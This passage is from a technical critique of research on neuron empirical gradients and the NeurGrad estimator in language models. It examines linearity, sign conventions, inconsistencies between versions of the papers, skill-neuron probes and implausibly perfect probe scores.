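Positive and negative neurons are almost equally common. In BERT-base, 50.2 per cent of neurons were positive and 49.8 per cent negative. In Llama2-7B, the shares were 46.0 and 45.9 per cent, and the rest had a NEG of zero. Zhao and colleagues conclude that anyone trying to strengthen an answer should check each neuron's polarity first, because raising activations indiscriminately would weaken the answer about as often as strengthen it.

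They also found that influence is spread across many neurons. They estimated every neuron's NEG with NeurGrad, a shortcut that needs only one backward pass, and added up the sizes from largest to smallest. The total kept rising until they had included practically every neuron. They take this as evidence against the idea that a few neurons control a fact while the others have no effect. The average size of the NEG increased towards the later layers in BERT, whereas in Llama2 it peaked in the middle layers, declined, and rose again at the end.

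Both findings are close to what we would expect even if most neurons had nothing to do with the fact. Adding almost any vector to the residual stream changes the answer's probability a little, and a vector unrelated to the answer is as likely to lower the probability as to raise it. If the NEGs in a layer were random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, half would be positive, the top tenth of neurons would account for only about 26 per cent of the total influence, and the running total would keep rising until the last neuron. The findings are good evidence against a few neurons controlling the answer on their own, but they don't show that the fact is stored in all the rest.

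A NEG also doesn't measure how much a neuron contributes to the current answer. In the toy network, neuron C is inactive but has the same NEG as A. The claim that nearly every neuron can change the answer therefore doesn't imply that nearly all of them help produce it.

Influence can be spread across many neurons and still be very uneven. Shreyas and colleagues searched for neurons whose output weights had an unusually large effect on the margin, and found between 38 and 66 in each of six medically trained models. One of these model families has 663,552 candidate neurons. Editing randomly chosen neurons one at a time had almost no effect. Setting all the selected neurons in a model to their average activations lowered accuracy on medical exam questions by 6 to 28 percentage points. The researchers didn't do the same to random groups of neurons, so it's unclear how much of this loss depended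 on which neurons were chosen.

### Shifting thousands of neurons together

If the effects of individual neurons were linear and independent, one could predict the effect of shifting many at once by adding them up:

Δ*P* ≈ Σ δ*ᵢ* × NEG*ᵢ*

Zhao and colleagues tested this by shifting groups of up to 4,096 neurons, again using NeurGrad to estimate the NEGs. They varied the maximum shift from 0.1 to 2 and correlated the predicted changes with the measured ones. In BERT-base the correlation stayed above 0.8 in every setting. In Llama2-7B it was less stable, but still above 0.5 for 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 2. Predictions became much less accurate with larger shifts and more neurons.

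These results are fairly good, considering that 4,096 neurons are a ninth of those in BERT-base. The same number is only about 1 per cent of the neurons in Llama2-7B, and a correlation of 0.5 means that the prediction accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, since it would be the same if every prediction were ten times too large.

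Adding up the effects of neurons must eventually fail, because a probability can't exceed 1. In the technical report, the sizes of the gradients of all neurons in BERT-base add up to 129.70. The predicted rise in probability from moving every neuron by just 0.01 in the direction that helps the answer is therefore about 1.3, which is impossible. For Llama2-7B, the total is 0.36 and the predicted rise is only 0.0036, so the limits of a probability don't constrain the sum there, though interactions between neurons might.

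Zhao and colleagues explain their results with a local-linearity hypothesis, which holds that the model's output is roughly a linear function of neuron activations near the values a prompt produces. The approximation works well when one neuron's activation changes slightly and gets worse as more neurons' activations change by larger amounts.

### Is the linearity global?

The subtitle of the published version by Zhao and colleagues refers to neurons' "global linear controllability". "Global" has to refer to neurons throughout the model, because the evidence for each neuron covers only a limited range of shifts. A nearly linear effect over that range is to be expected, since any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch and one neuron among hundreds of thousands usually changes the output very little. Llama2-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so a total gradient of 0.36 gives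 an average of about one millionth per neuron. Shifting a neuron with that average gradient by 2 changes the answer's probability by about 0.000002.

The neurons with the largest gradients are a harder test of linearity, and most of them passed. This suggests that later layers don't usually respond abruptly when a single activation changes by 2. It is the best evidence that linearity isn't limited to small effects, although it would be stronger if the results included how much each neuron changed the probability.

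Larger interventions on selected neurons often have nonlinear effects. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, looked for neurons that make Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French without examples. They sampled neurons from the 16 with the largest predicted effect and shifted them by various amounts. The logit of the right French word changed nonlinearly, and shifting some neurons lowered it, although the method had predicted an increase for all of them. Pairs of neurons in different layers also interacted, and the best setting required different strengths for the two.

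This experiment was on the outputs of attention heads, so it doesn't contradict the results for feed-forward neurons. It also tracked a logit, so the curves did not arise because probabilities are limited to between 0 and 1. Ernst and colleagues conclude that a single gradient is unreliable for choosing neurons to steer with, and they repeatedly re-estimate the effects as the intervention changes.

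A single feed-forward neuron can also have a large effect. In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave five models equal amounts of good and bad news about 427 companies and asked whether to buy or sell the shares. The score was the number of "buy" decisions minus the number of "sell" decisions, divided by the total, so it ran from −1 to 1. Park and colleagues used gradients to shortlist neurons in each model, then chose the one that gave the most accurate control. Shifting the chosen neuron moved the score steadily in one direction in all five models, and across nearly the whole range in four of them.

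Unmodified, Qwen3-8B scored 0.575, a strong preference for buying. Adding −11.44 to a single activation brought the score to −0.010 and changed 29.6 per cent of the decisions. That shift is nearly six times the largest used to fit a NEG, and the score must flatten out near −1 and 1, so the score does not change linearly with the activation over the full range. For control, though, it may be enough that the score always moves in the same direction as the shift grows.

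### From activations to parameters

An activation is not a parameter, but shifting one at every token position is equivalent to changing a parameter. Raising a neuron's activation by δ everywhere adds δ times its output weights, δ*v*, to the layer's output at each position. Adding δ*v* to the layer's output bias, a constant vector that the layer adds to its result, does exactly the same:

*b* → *b* + δ*v*

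Llama models have no such bias, but one could add it without changing anything else. For small shifts, the slope of the probability is then the derivative of *P* with respect to the bias, in the direction of the neuron's output weights:

*v* · ∂*P*/∂*b* = Σₜ *v* · *gₜ*

As before, *gₜ* is the gradient of *P* with respect to the layer's output at position *t*. In the toy network, raising C's activation by 1 adds (0, −1) to the layer's output.

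A bias edit differs from scaling the neuron's output weights. Making *v* 10 per cent larger adds 0.1*av* to the layer's output, so it has no effect at positions where the neuron is inactive. The bias edit adds the same vector at every position in any text. Park and colleagues implement their dial by adding a constant to one activation at every position, in both the prompt and the model's reply, which is exactly a bias edit. It had little effect on seven tests of other abilities, with a largest change of 1.6 percentage points.

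No fixed change to the bias can reproduce a shift applied only at the last position, because a bias also acts on all the earlier tokens. The slope for such a shift is a single term of the sum, *v* · *gₜ* for the final *t*. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses last-position interventions on feed-forward neurons, and Ernst and colleagues use them on attention heads. In the last layer, intervening at every position has the same effect on the next token as intervening only at the last position, but in earlier layers the effects can differ.

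Zhao and colleagues say that they read the probability at the final position, but they do not say where they apply the shift. Their NEGs may therefore measure the effect of either a bias edit or a change at one token. Someone using the results to change the model's parameters would need to know which.

The shift may also not have been a plain addition. The fit uses pairs of shifts of equal size and opposite sign, so quadratic curvature doesn't affect the slope. If the line is nearly straight, the NEG should therefore be almost identical to the ordinary activation gradient, with the same sign. But Zhao and colleagues report that the two often have opposite signs, and that the mismatch depends on the sign of the activation. Moving each activation away from zero when δ is positive, instead of always increasing it, would produce this pattern, because negative activations would be lowered. In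 that case, the matching bias edit would add *v* for a neuron with a positive activation and subtract it for one with a negative activation.

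## Can one backward pass replace the measured slope?

Measuring a neuron empirical gradient takes about 100 forward passes per neuron and prompt, so covering all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B would take 35 million passes for every prompt. Even the 20 shifts that determine the slope would take 7 million. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose NeurGrad, which estimates every neuron's slope from one forward and one backward pass:

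NeurGrad = ∂*P*/∂*a* × sign(*a*)

Here ∂*P*/∂*a* is the gradient of the correct token's probability with respect to the activation *a*, and sign(*a*) is 1 for a positive activation and −1 for a negative one. The formula came from experiment. Plain gradients were close to the measured slopes in size, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their absolute values, but they often had the opposite sign. Multiplying them by sign(*a*) removed most of the mismatch.

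Each forward pass used to measure a slope gives the probability of every token, so the same runs yield slopes for any number of target tokens. A backward pass covers every neuron but only one target token. Comparing four answer options therefore takes four backward passes, which is still a tiny fraction of the computation needed to measure the slopes.

### Agreement with the measured slopes

Zhao and colleagues tested the estimates on 1,000 prompts, with 100 random neurons per prompt. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the measured slopes, and the average error in millionths of probability per unit of activation.

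| Model | Correlation, plain gradient | Correlation, integrated gradients | Correlation, NeurGrad | Error, integrated gradients | Error, NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.89 | 0.74 | 0.9998 | 3,000 | 26 |
| BERT-large | −0.93 | 0.72 | 0.996 | 2,100 | 190 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
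| Llama3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.03 | – | 1.000 | – | 0.59 |

On Llama2-7B, NeurGrad took 0.161 seconds, barely longer than the plain gradient, while integrated gradients took 19.3 seconds. In a Japanese paper, *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合*, the same three researchers (趙, 江 and 吉永, 2025) explain that their version of integrated gradients changes the activations of each feed-forward layer in turn and needs several runs each time. Integrated gradients took 26 times as long as the plain gradient on BERT-base and 134 times as long on the much deeper Llama2-7B.

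NeurGrad had the highest correlation in every model, but integrated gradients had a lower error in Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B and nearly the same error in Qwen2.5-7B. These low errors are weak evidence of accuracy. Integrated gradients estimates the total change in probability rather than the change per unit, so its scores are close to zero when activations are small, and zero is a good guess in these models. The average gradient in Llama2-7B is about one millionth, so a method that returned zero for every neuron would have a slightly lower average error than either method in the table.

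By the same comparison, NeurGrad works much better in BERT. The total in Zhao and colleagues' 2024 technical report implies an average gradient of about 3,500 millionths in BERT-base, so an error of 26 millionths is less than 1 per cent of the average. In Llama2-7B, the error is about as large as the gradient itself. Rounding noise in the measured slopes may explain part of that error. Measuring a slope involves subtracting two nearly equal probabilities, and a backward pass avoids this, so it could be more accurate than the measurement it is judged against for many neurons in large models.

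The perfect correlation in Llama2-70B is weaker evidence than it looks. On that model, the plain gradient had an average error of 220 millionths, compared with 0.59 millionths for NeurGrad. The two estimates differ only in sign, so the gradients in the sample must average at least 110 millionths in size. The technical report's total implies an average of about half a millionth for the whole model. A few very large gradients therefore probably dominate the sample, and an estimate that gets those right will have a correlation near 1 even if it does badly on the rest.

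### Shifting the top-ranked neurons

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing the top-ranked neurons raises the right token's probability. For each of 1,000 prompts, they took the top 1, 4 or 16 neurons by each method, then raised the activations of positive neurons and lowered those of negative ones by between 0.1 and 1. In Llama2-7B, the neurons chosen by NeurGrad consistently produced a larger increase than those chosen by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability increase. NeurGrad also beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients in both BERT models, where the changes in probability were much larger.

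The comparison puts integrated gradients and the log-probability increase at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues used only neurons with positive scores for these methods, which excluded about half of the useful candidates. Integrated gradients also give negative scores, which Li and colleagues use to find neurons that harm performance. The test also suits a slope better than a measure of contribution. A neuron with a steep slope and an activation near zero has a low integrated-gradient score because removing it would change little, but shifting its activation by 1 could change a lot.

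The comparison with the plain gradient mainly tests whether each method shifts neurons in the right direction. NeurGrad changes only the sign of a gradient, so if Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by gradient size under both methods, they shifted the same neurons, sometimes in opposite directions. In that case, NeurGrad's better result confirms that its signs suited the kind of shift used in this experiment, but it doesn't explain why the plain gradient's signs were wrong.

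### Why the signs should already agree

The slope of a line fitted to equal shifts in both directions is almost the same as the derivative. For a smooth curve, the change in probability after a shift of δ is

Δ*P*(δ) = *P*′δ + *P*″δ²/2 + *P*‴δ³/6 + …

where *P*′, *P*″ and *P*‴ are the first three derivatives at the neuron's actual activation. The least-squares formula for the NEG multiplies this series by δ, which turns the second term into a multiple of δ³ that cancels between each shift and its opposite. This leaves

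NEG ≈ *P*′ + (*P*‴/6) × (Σ δ⁴ ÷ Σ δ²)

For shifts from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.2, the NEG is about *P*′ + 0.44*P*‴. Forcing the line through the origin does not change the slope, because the shifts add up to zero.

Mathematicians call this estimator the Lanczos derivative. *Differentiation by integration using orthogonal polynomials, a survey* (2011) describes how Lanczos derived it by fitting a line to evenly spaced points on both sides of a value. According to *Error analysis of a class of derivative estimators for noisy signals* (2011), its error shrinks roughly with the square of the range. A sharp corner in the curve doesn't cause a reversal either, because the estimate approaches the average of the slopes on the two sides as the range shrinks, according to a proof cited in *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)* (2026).

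The derivative and the fitted slope can be close even when a neuron's probability curve only just counts as linear. For neuron A in the toy network, the derivative at its actual activation is 0.105 and the fitted slope is 0.117, which is 11 per cent larger.

In BERT-base, the sizes of the gradients and measured slopes differ by less than 1 per cent on average, so curvature cannot explain why the plain gradient has a correlation of −0.89 with the NEG. If the experiment simply added δ to each activation, that correlation should be close to +1. Zhao and colleagues also define the NEG as the derivative ∂*P*/∂*a* when they explain linearity. Under that definition, the sign factor would make the estimate wrong for every neuron with a negative activation.

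Ernst and colleagues use no such factor. They estimate the effect of adding δ to an activation as δ times the gradient, whatever the activation's sign. They address unreliable gradients by changing the rules of the backward pass, as RelP does.

### Where the reversal could come from

The published numbers suggest that the experiment moved activations away from zero, replacing *a* with *a* + δ × sign(*a*). The slope with respect to δ would then be sign(*a*) × *P*′ by the chain rule, which is NeurGrad. This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues don't describe such a shift, but it accounts for several of their results.

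The factor sign(*a*) explains why the plain gradient's correlation with the measured slope varies so much between models. If the measured slope is always sign(*a*) × *P*′, and the slopes average about zero, this correlation equals the share of the total squared gradient that belongs to neurons with positive activations minus the share that belongs to neurons with negative ones. A correlation of −0.89 therefore means that about 95 per cent belongs to neurons with negative activations. That is plausible in BERT-base, where activations average −0.04 and rarely go below −0.17, so most are probably slightly negative. In Llama models, whose gated neurons often have activations of either sign, the correlations are between −0.13 and 0.30.

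This pattern also rules out the simpler explanation that the researchers reversed every gradient by differentiating the loss instead of the probability. If they had, the plain gradient would have a strongly negative correlation in Llama models too. They also didn't multiply each activation by 1 + δ. That would give a slope of *a* × *P*′, which has the right sign but the wrong size, and in BERT the sizes match almost perfectly.

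A mistake in computing the gradients could in principle produce the same mismatch. The extra sign would then be in the gradients, and the measured slopes would be correct. The log-probability increase is evidence against this because it needs no gradient. It measures how much a neuron's current output adds to the answer's log-probability, so its sign depends on the activation's sign. Activations in Llama2-7B average about zero, so this score should correlate only weakly with an ordinary slope. But its correlation with the measured slopes was 0.65, compared with 0.30 for the plain gradient. The extra sign is therefore more likely to be in the shifts.

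A direct test needs only one neuron with a clearly negative activation, such as −3. The test adds 0.1 to the activation in one run, subtracts 0.1 in another, and compares the change in probability with the derivative from an ordinary backward pass. If the signs agree, a plain shift needs no correction. Zhao and colleagues have released their code, so a reader could check which kind of shift they used by finding the line that applies it.

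### The extra minus sign

The formula for NeurGrad changed between versions. The 2024 technical report and the Japanese paper of March 2025 give it as sign(*a*) × −∂*P*/∂*a*. The ACL conference version of July 2025 has no minus sign, although all three report nearly perfect correlations for NeurGrad in BERT.

The two formulas give opposite signs, so they can't both be right. To turn a correlation of −0.89 into one of nearly +1, the factor must reverse the sign of most gradients. The ACL formula reverses them where activations are negative, and the earlier one where they are positive. BERT's activations appear to be mostly negative, so the ACL formula fits the results, and the extra minus in the earlier one is probably a misprint. Implementing the earlier formula as printed would give the wrong polarity for nearly every neuron.

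Other numbers also changed between versions. NeurGrad's correlation in Llama2-7B was 0.98 in the technical report and 0.81 in both later papers, while in Llama2-70B it rose from 0.78 to 1.000. The versions describe nearly the same experiment, so the correlations may depend heavily on which neurons were sampled. The ACL paper gives the plain gradient's average correlation as −0.429, but the seven values in its table average −0.22. The values for the six models in the Japanese paper average −0.43, so the −0.429 probably comes from an earlier set of models.

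The integrated-gradient and NeurGrad results that the ACL paper lists for BERT-base are the ones the technical report lists for BERT-large, and vice versa, while the plain-gradient results are not swapped. In an appendix table of the Japanese paper, the column for the share of linear neurons repeats NeurGrad's correlations exactly and contradicts the shares in the main text. These errors don't change the main finding, since NeurGrad's correlation is above 0.99 for both BERT models either way, but they make small differences between models hard to trust.

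### What a positive neuron is

If the shifts did move activations away from zero, polarity has a different meaning from the stated one. A neuron is then positive if moving its activation further from zero makes the right token more likely, even if that means lowering a negative activation. NeurGrad is then the activation times the gradient, divided by the activation's absolute value, so it has the same sign as the neuron's estimated contribution to the current answer.

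This second meaning has an advantage in gated models. When the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation depends on chance in training, so does the sign of the plain gradient, but NeurGrad is the same for either sign.

However, NeurGrad works badly for activations near zero. Activations of 0.01 and −0.01 leave the model in almost the same state, yet their NeurGrad estimates have opposite signs. An activation of exactly zero has no direction away from zero, and the technical report sets its estimate to zero. This affected an average of only 103 neurons in BERT-base and none in the Llama2 models, but in a ReLU model it would affect most neurons on a typical input. In the toy network, neuron C would score zero even though raising its activation would increase *F*. For an edit that adds a fixed amount to an activation, the plain gradient gives the right direction in all these cases, and it comes from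 the same backward pass.

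## Do empirical gradients show which neurons carry a skill?

A neuron empirical gradient measures one neuron's effect on one token after one prompt. A skill such as recognising paraphrases applies to many prompts, so finding the neurons behind it means finding a pattern that holds across them. Zhao and colleagues look for such patterns in 22 tasks by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from neurons' gradients. A probe can succeed because its neurons carry the skill, but also because they control the answer's format or because of a mistake in the experiment.

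### Skill neurons found by activation

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "skill neurons" in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*. They studied RoBERTa-base, an older model that fills in missing words. They put a few vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the text and adjusted them until the model did a task well, leaving the model's weights fixed. Then they recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation at the soft prompts.

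For a two-way task, they used the neuron's average activation over the training examples as a threshold. Activations above it count as predictions of one label, and those below it as predictions of the other. A neuron's predictivity is the larger of its accuracy and one minus its accuracy, so a neuron that is reliably wrong also scores highly. On sentences from film reviews, the best single neuron identified the sentiment correctly 91.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.8 per cent for the whole model.

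The best of many thousands of neurons will score well partly by luck. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search in a model with random weights, where the best neuron reached only 52.8 per cent accuracy. The best neuron in the trained model with random, untuned soft prompts reached 78.1 per cent, which suggests that most of the signal comes from the model's original training. The same comparison showed almost no difference for tweets, with accuracies of 48.3 and 48.2 per cent.

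Two other tests by Wang and colleagues address whether the neurons carry a skill. In the first, adding noise to the top neurons' activations hurt task performance much more than adding it to random neurons. For tweets, neurons found on other sentiment tasks also mattered more than neurons found on unrelated tasks. In the second, they tuned the model to answer with random words instead of natural labels, and the ranking of neurons stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

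High activation during a task is weaker evidence that a neuron carries a skill. *SelectInfer* (2026) compares the 40 per cent of neurons that are most active on different sets of prompts. These groups of neurons overlapped by 59 to 70 per cent within a task but only 24 to 26 per cent between tasks, which the paper interprets as evidence of task-specific neurons. The overlap between tasks is about what two random groups of this size would have (25 per cent), if overlap means the shared neurons divided by all the neurons in either group. But the neurons that stay active within a task could also be responding to the topic or layout of its prompts.

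### Three probes based on gradients

Zhao and colleagues say that earlier searches for skill neurons, including one by Song and colleagues in 2024, relied on activations and mainly covered basic tasks. Their own probes use NeurGrad with one backward pass per answer option, so each neuron gets a separate gradient for each option.

One of their tasks is PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs that use nearly the same words. In one pair, the first sentence names a director and then three producers, and the second gives the same names with the producers first. The prompt asks whether the second sentence is a paraphrase, and the right answer is "yes". Suppose a probe uses three neurons with these invented gradients:

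| Neuron | Gradient for "yes" | Gradient for "no" | Usual sign for the right answer in training | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | −4 | Positive | Yes |
| 2 | −3 | +3 | Negative | Yes |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | Negative | No |

The first probe has neurons vote by polarity, the sign of their gradients. During training, it records whether each neuron's gradient for the right answer is usually positive or negative, and ranks the neurons by how consistent that sign is. On a new question, a neuron votes for every option for which its gradient has the usual sign. Here "yes" wins by two votes to one.

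The second probe uses what Zhao and colleagues call a magnitude vote, which records whether a neuron usually has its highest or lowest gradient for the right answer. Neuron 1 usually has its highest, and the other two their lowest, so the votes are the same as before. Only the order of the gradients matters, so replacing +4 and −4 with +400 and −400 would not change the votes. When there are two options with opposite gradients, the positive gradient is always the highest, so the two kinds of vote should agree. On the six two-option tasks, the two probes' accuracies differed by at most 0.3 percentage points when the prompts included solved examples.

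The third probe is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. For each neuron, its input is the option with the largest gradient, here "yes", "no" and "yes". Each tree checks one neuron at a time, and the result determines which neuron it checks next. The forest can therefore use combinations of neurons, whereas both votes treat each neuron separately.

A neuron that always pushes the model towards "yes" doesn't help these probes, because "yes" is right only half the time. A useful neuron has to push towards the right answer, whichever it is. NeurGrad's sign factor can make a neuron appear to do this even if its plain gradient never changes direction. Suppose a neuron's output weights always favour "yes", and its activation is positive for paraphrases and negative for other pairs. NeurGrad is then positive for the right answer every time, but all the information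 about the question comes from the activation. Comparing these probes with activation-based ones therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effects of gradients and activations. Running the probes again with plain gradients would show how much the sign factor contributes.

### Results on 22 tasks

Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark called MCEval8K, which covers grammar, text classification, inference, factual knowledge, self-reflection (such as spotting hallucinations) and multilingual tasks. Each task has 8,000 multiple-choice questions, except for one with 4,230. They use 6,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing the number of neurons and 1,000 for testing, and each option is right equally often. In Llama2-7B, the average accuracies over the 22 tasks were:

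| Method | No solved examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Model's own answer | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Polarity vote | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Magnitude vote | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The magnitude vote was more accurate than the model's own answers on 21 of the 22 tasks in both settings. Zhao and colleagues conclude that gradients capture meaningful information about language skills. However, the probe learns from up to 6,000 labelled questions, while the model sees a few examples at most. On PAWS without examples, the model scored exactly 0.500, as it would if it gave the same answer to every question. On a three-option stereotype test, it scored about 0.10, far below guessing, so it consistently preferred a wrong option. In such cases, a probe can score much higher just by learning to correct the model's bias.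 A fairer baseline would use the same labelled questions to adjust the model's option probabilities.

The gains fit this explanation. With solved examples, the magnitude vote outperformed the model by about 33 percentage points on grammatical errors and 30 on paraphrases, both tasks where the model scored near chance. It outperformed the model by only 1.5 to 2.8 points on the three main tests of factual and common-sense knowledge.

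The polarity vote ranks neurons by the sign of their gradient for the right answer and ignores their gradients for the wrong answers, so a neuron that makes every option more likely can rank highly and then vote for all of them. This may be why, without solved examples, the polarity vote was less accurate than the model itself on seven tasks.

### Gradients or activations?

Zhao and colleagues also compared the magnitude vote with an activation-based probe on six tasks. The table shows the gradient probe's accuracy minus the activation probe's, in percentage points:

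| Task | Llama3.2-3B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | −1.5 | +4.5 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| News topics | −8.1 | −14.7 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Paraphrases | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Common sense | +1.0 | +2.6 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Hallucinations | −4.2 | −0.5 | −4.8 | −0.9 |
| Multilingual facts | +0.7 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.4 |

They conclude that gradients work better on tasks that depend on knowledge. The evidence is thin, because each accuracy comes from about 1,000 test questions. An accuracy of *p* then has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1000). At 0.64 that is 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3 points. Both probes are tested on the same questions, so some of the error cancels when their accuracies are compared. If exactly one of the two is right on 10 per cent of the questions, the standard error of the difference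 is about 1 point, and if that share is 20 per cent, it is about 1.4.

By this standard, the 2.6-point lead on common sense in Llama2-7B is borderline, and none of the other leads on the two knowledge tasks is distinguishable from chance. The leads all favor the same probe in the Llama models, but they favor the other probe in Qwen. The activation probe's lead on news topics is far too large to be chance. In Llama2-7B, the activation probe scored 0.849 and the gradient probe scored 0.702.

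The gradient probe has its largest lead in labelling named entities, one of the simpler linguistic tasks. This fits poorly with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that models learn simple linguistic skills thoroughly, while complex knowledge remains undertrained and so shows up better in gradients. Zhao and colleagues also argue that an activation can make only two-way distinctions, whereas gradients provide a separate value for each option. This doesn't seem to be a serious limitation, since activations have their largest lead on news topics, a task with four options.

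### How many neurons the probes need

For the magnitude vote, Zhao and colleagues tried 14 group sizes from 1 to 8,192 neurons and kept the one that did best on the validation questions. With solved examples in the prompt, 256 or fewer of the model's 352,256 neurons were enough for 18 of the 22 tasks. Accuracy improved only slowly beyond 128 training questions.

The exceptions were news topics and three knowledge tasks, which needed 512 to 8,192 neurons. Zhao and colleagues infer that factual tasks involve more neurons because they are more complex. Their results without solved examples contradict this, since the best sizes for the same three knowledge tasks were only 4, 16 and 4 neurons, and news topics needed only 2. For detecting grammatical errors, the best size rose from 64 neurons with examples to 1,024 without. If accuracy changes little with group size, small chance differences in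 the validation questions can determine which size scores best.

These numbers also measure how many neurons improve a vote in which every neuron counts equally, which may differ from how many neurons the model uses. Groups of much lower-ranked neurons can do better than guessing too.

### A skill or an answer format?

To find out whether skill neurons depend on the wording of the prompt, Zhao and colleagues wrote 12 versions of the PAWS prompt, with different instructions, solved examples and answer tokens. They selected 32 neurons with version X, tested them on version Y, and computed

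robustness = (accuracy on Y with neurons from X − chance) ÷ (accuracy on Y with neurons from Y − chance)

where a negative numerator counts as zero. Robustness stayed near 1 when the instructions or examples changed, but fell sharply when the answers changed between "yes" and "no" and the letters "a" and "b".

A neuron that detects paraphrases should help with either kind of answer, because both require the same comparison of the two sentences. The fall therefore suggests that many of the selected neurons help turn a decision into a particular word. But the yes/no prompt lacks the list of options found in the lettered prompts, so the change in layout could account for part of the fall.

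The robustness to new instructions is also limited evidence that the neurons carry the skill. In all four lettered versions, "a" means the sentences differ and "b" means they match, so neurons tied to the letters would transfer between these versions as easily as neurons tied to the skill. Reversing the letters would distinguish the two kinds of neurons. Another useful test would be to apply neurons chosen on PAWS to the hallucination and toxicity tasks, which also have yes/no answers. If the neurons worked there, they would probably not be specific to paraphrases.

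The gradients for "yes" and "no" are almost mirror images. On 6,000 PAWS prompts, 97.21 per cent of neurons had opposite signs for the two words, and the correlation between the two sets of gradients was −0.9996. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign of strong polarity, and use it to explain why simple votes work. But it follows from the way probabilities add up. If *R* is the total probability of all other tokens, then *P*(yes) + *P*(no) + *R* = 1, and differentiating with respect to an activation gives

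∂*P*(yes)/∂*a* + ∂*P*(no)/∂*a* = −∂*R*/∂*a*

When the model is almost certain to answer "yes" or "no", *R* is close to zero and can hardly change, so when the probability of "yes" rises, that of "no" must fall by almost the same amount. This holds for every neuron, including those that have nothing to do with paraphrases, so the second gradient adds almost no information to the first.

Gradients were on average 5.36 times as large when the prompt included solved examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples activate skill neurons. But the examples also indicate which tokens count as answers, which makes those tokens more likely and may explain the larger gradients. The gradient of an option's probability *P* contains the factor *P*(1 − *P*), so raising *P* from 0.05 to 0.5 would by itself make the gradient 5.3 times as large.

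Comparing prompts that differ only slightly can reduce the influence of format. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers, and records activations and gradients at every feed-forward neuron for both. Neurons that respond to the layout behave the same way on both inputs, so the comparison excludes them. Neurons tied to a particular answer word can remain, because the answers differ.

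### The forest's perfect scores

The random forest scored 1.000 on eight tasks with solved examples and on eight without. Zhao and colleagues attribute its advantage to interactions between neurons, but several of these scores are too high to be credible.

One of the eight tasks is to guess from the text of an Amazon review how many stars, from one to five, the customer gave the product. People who write similar reviews may give four stars or five, so no reader could be right 1,000 times out of 1,000. On the multilingual version of the task, the forest scored only 0.682 with solved examples.

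Another is TempLAMA, which asks in which year a statement was true, such as that a certain politician was a member of the US House of Representatives. Llama2-7B scored 0.260 with solved examples, where guessing gives 0.250, and the magnitude vote scored 0.411. The model might contain some information that it fails to use. But Zhao and colleagues drew the three wrong years at random from 2009 to 2020, and they describe no step to exclude years in which the statement was also true. If a politician served for a decade, several options could be correct, and knowing when the politician served would not be enough to pick the one the dataset marks as right.

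The perfect scores also depend on the prompt. On MyriadLAMA, the forest scored 1.000 without solved examples and 0.746 with them. On multilingual part-of-speech tagging, it scored 0.774 without them and 1.000 with them. Duplicate questions in the dataset would probably have raised scores with both prompts, so a fault in particular runs seems more likely. For example, the forest may have been tested on its training questions in those runs, since a forest with no limit on tree depth can reproduce its training labels almost perfectly.

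With solved examples, excluding the eight tasks with perfect scores shrinks the forest's average lead over the magnitude vote from 19 percentage points to 7. The forest was less accurate than the vote on four of the remaining 14 tasks. Even a real lead would not prove that neurons interact, because the forest can also give some neurons more weight than others, whereas the vote counts them equally. A linear classifier with a separate weight for each neuron would show how much of the lead comes from weighting alone.

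### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could learn by memorising. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

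A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labels. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

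The idea needs adapting for questions that each appear once. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the labels at random, retrains the probe, and averages over ten repetitions. In a sound experiment, a probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new questions. If the forest kept its perfect scores, something would be wrong. But which errors the test can catch depends on how the researcher shuffles:

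| Possible leak | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The test set contains training questions | Shuffle the labels before splitting the data |
| The right answer influences the probe's inputs | Shuffle the labels before computing the inputs |
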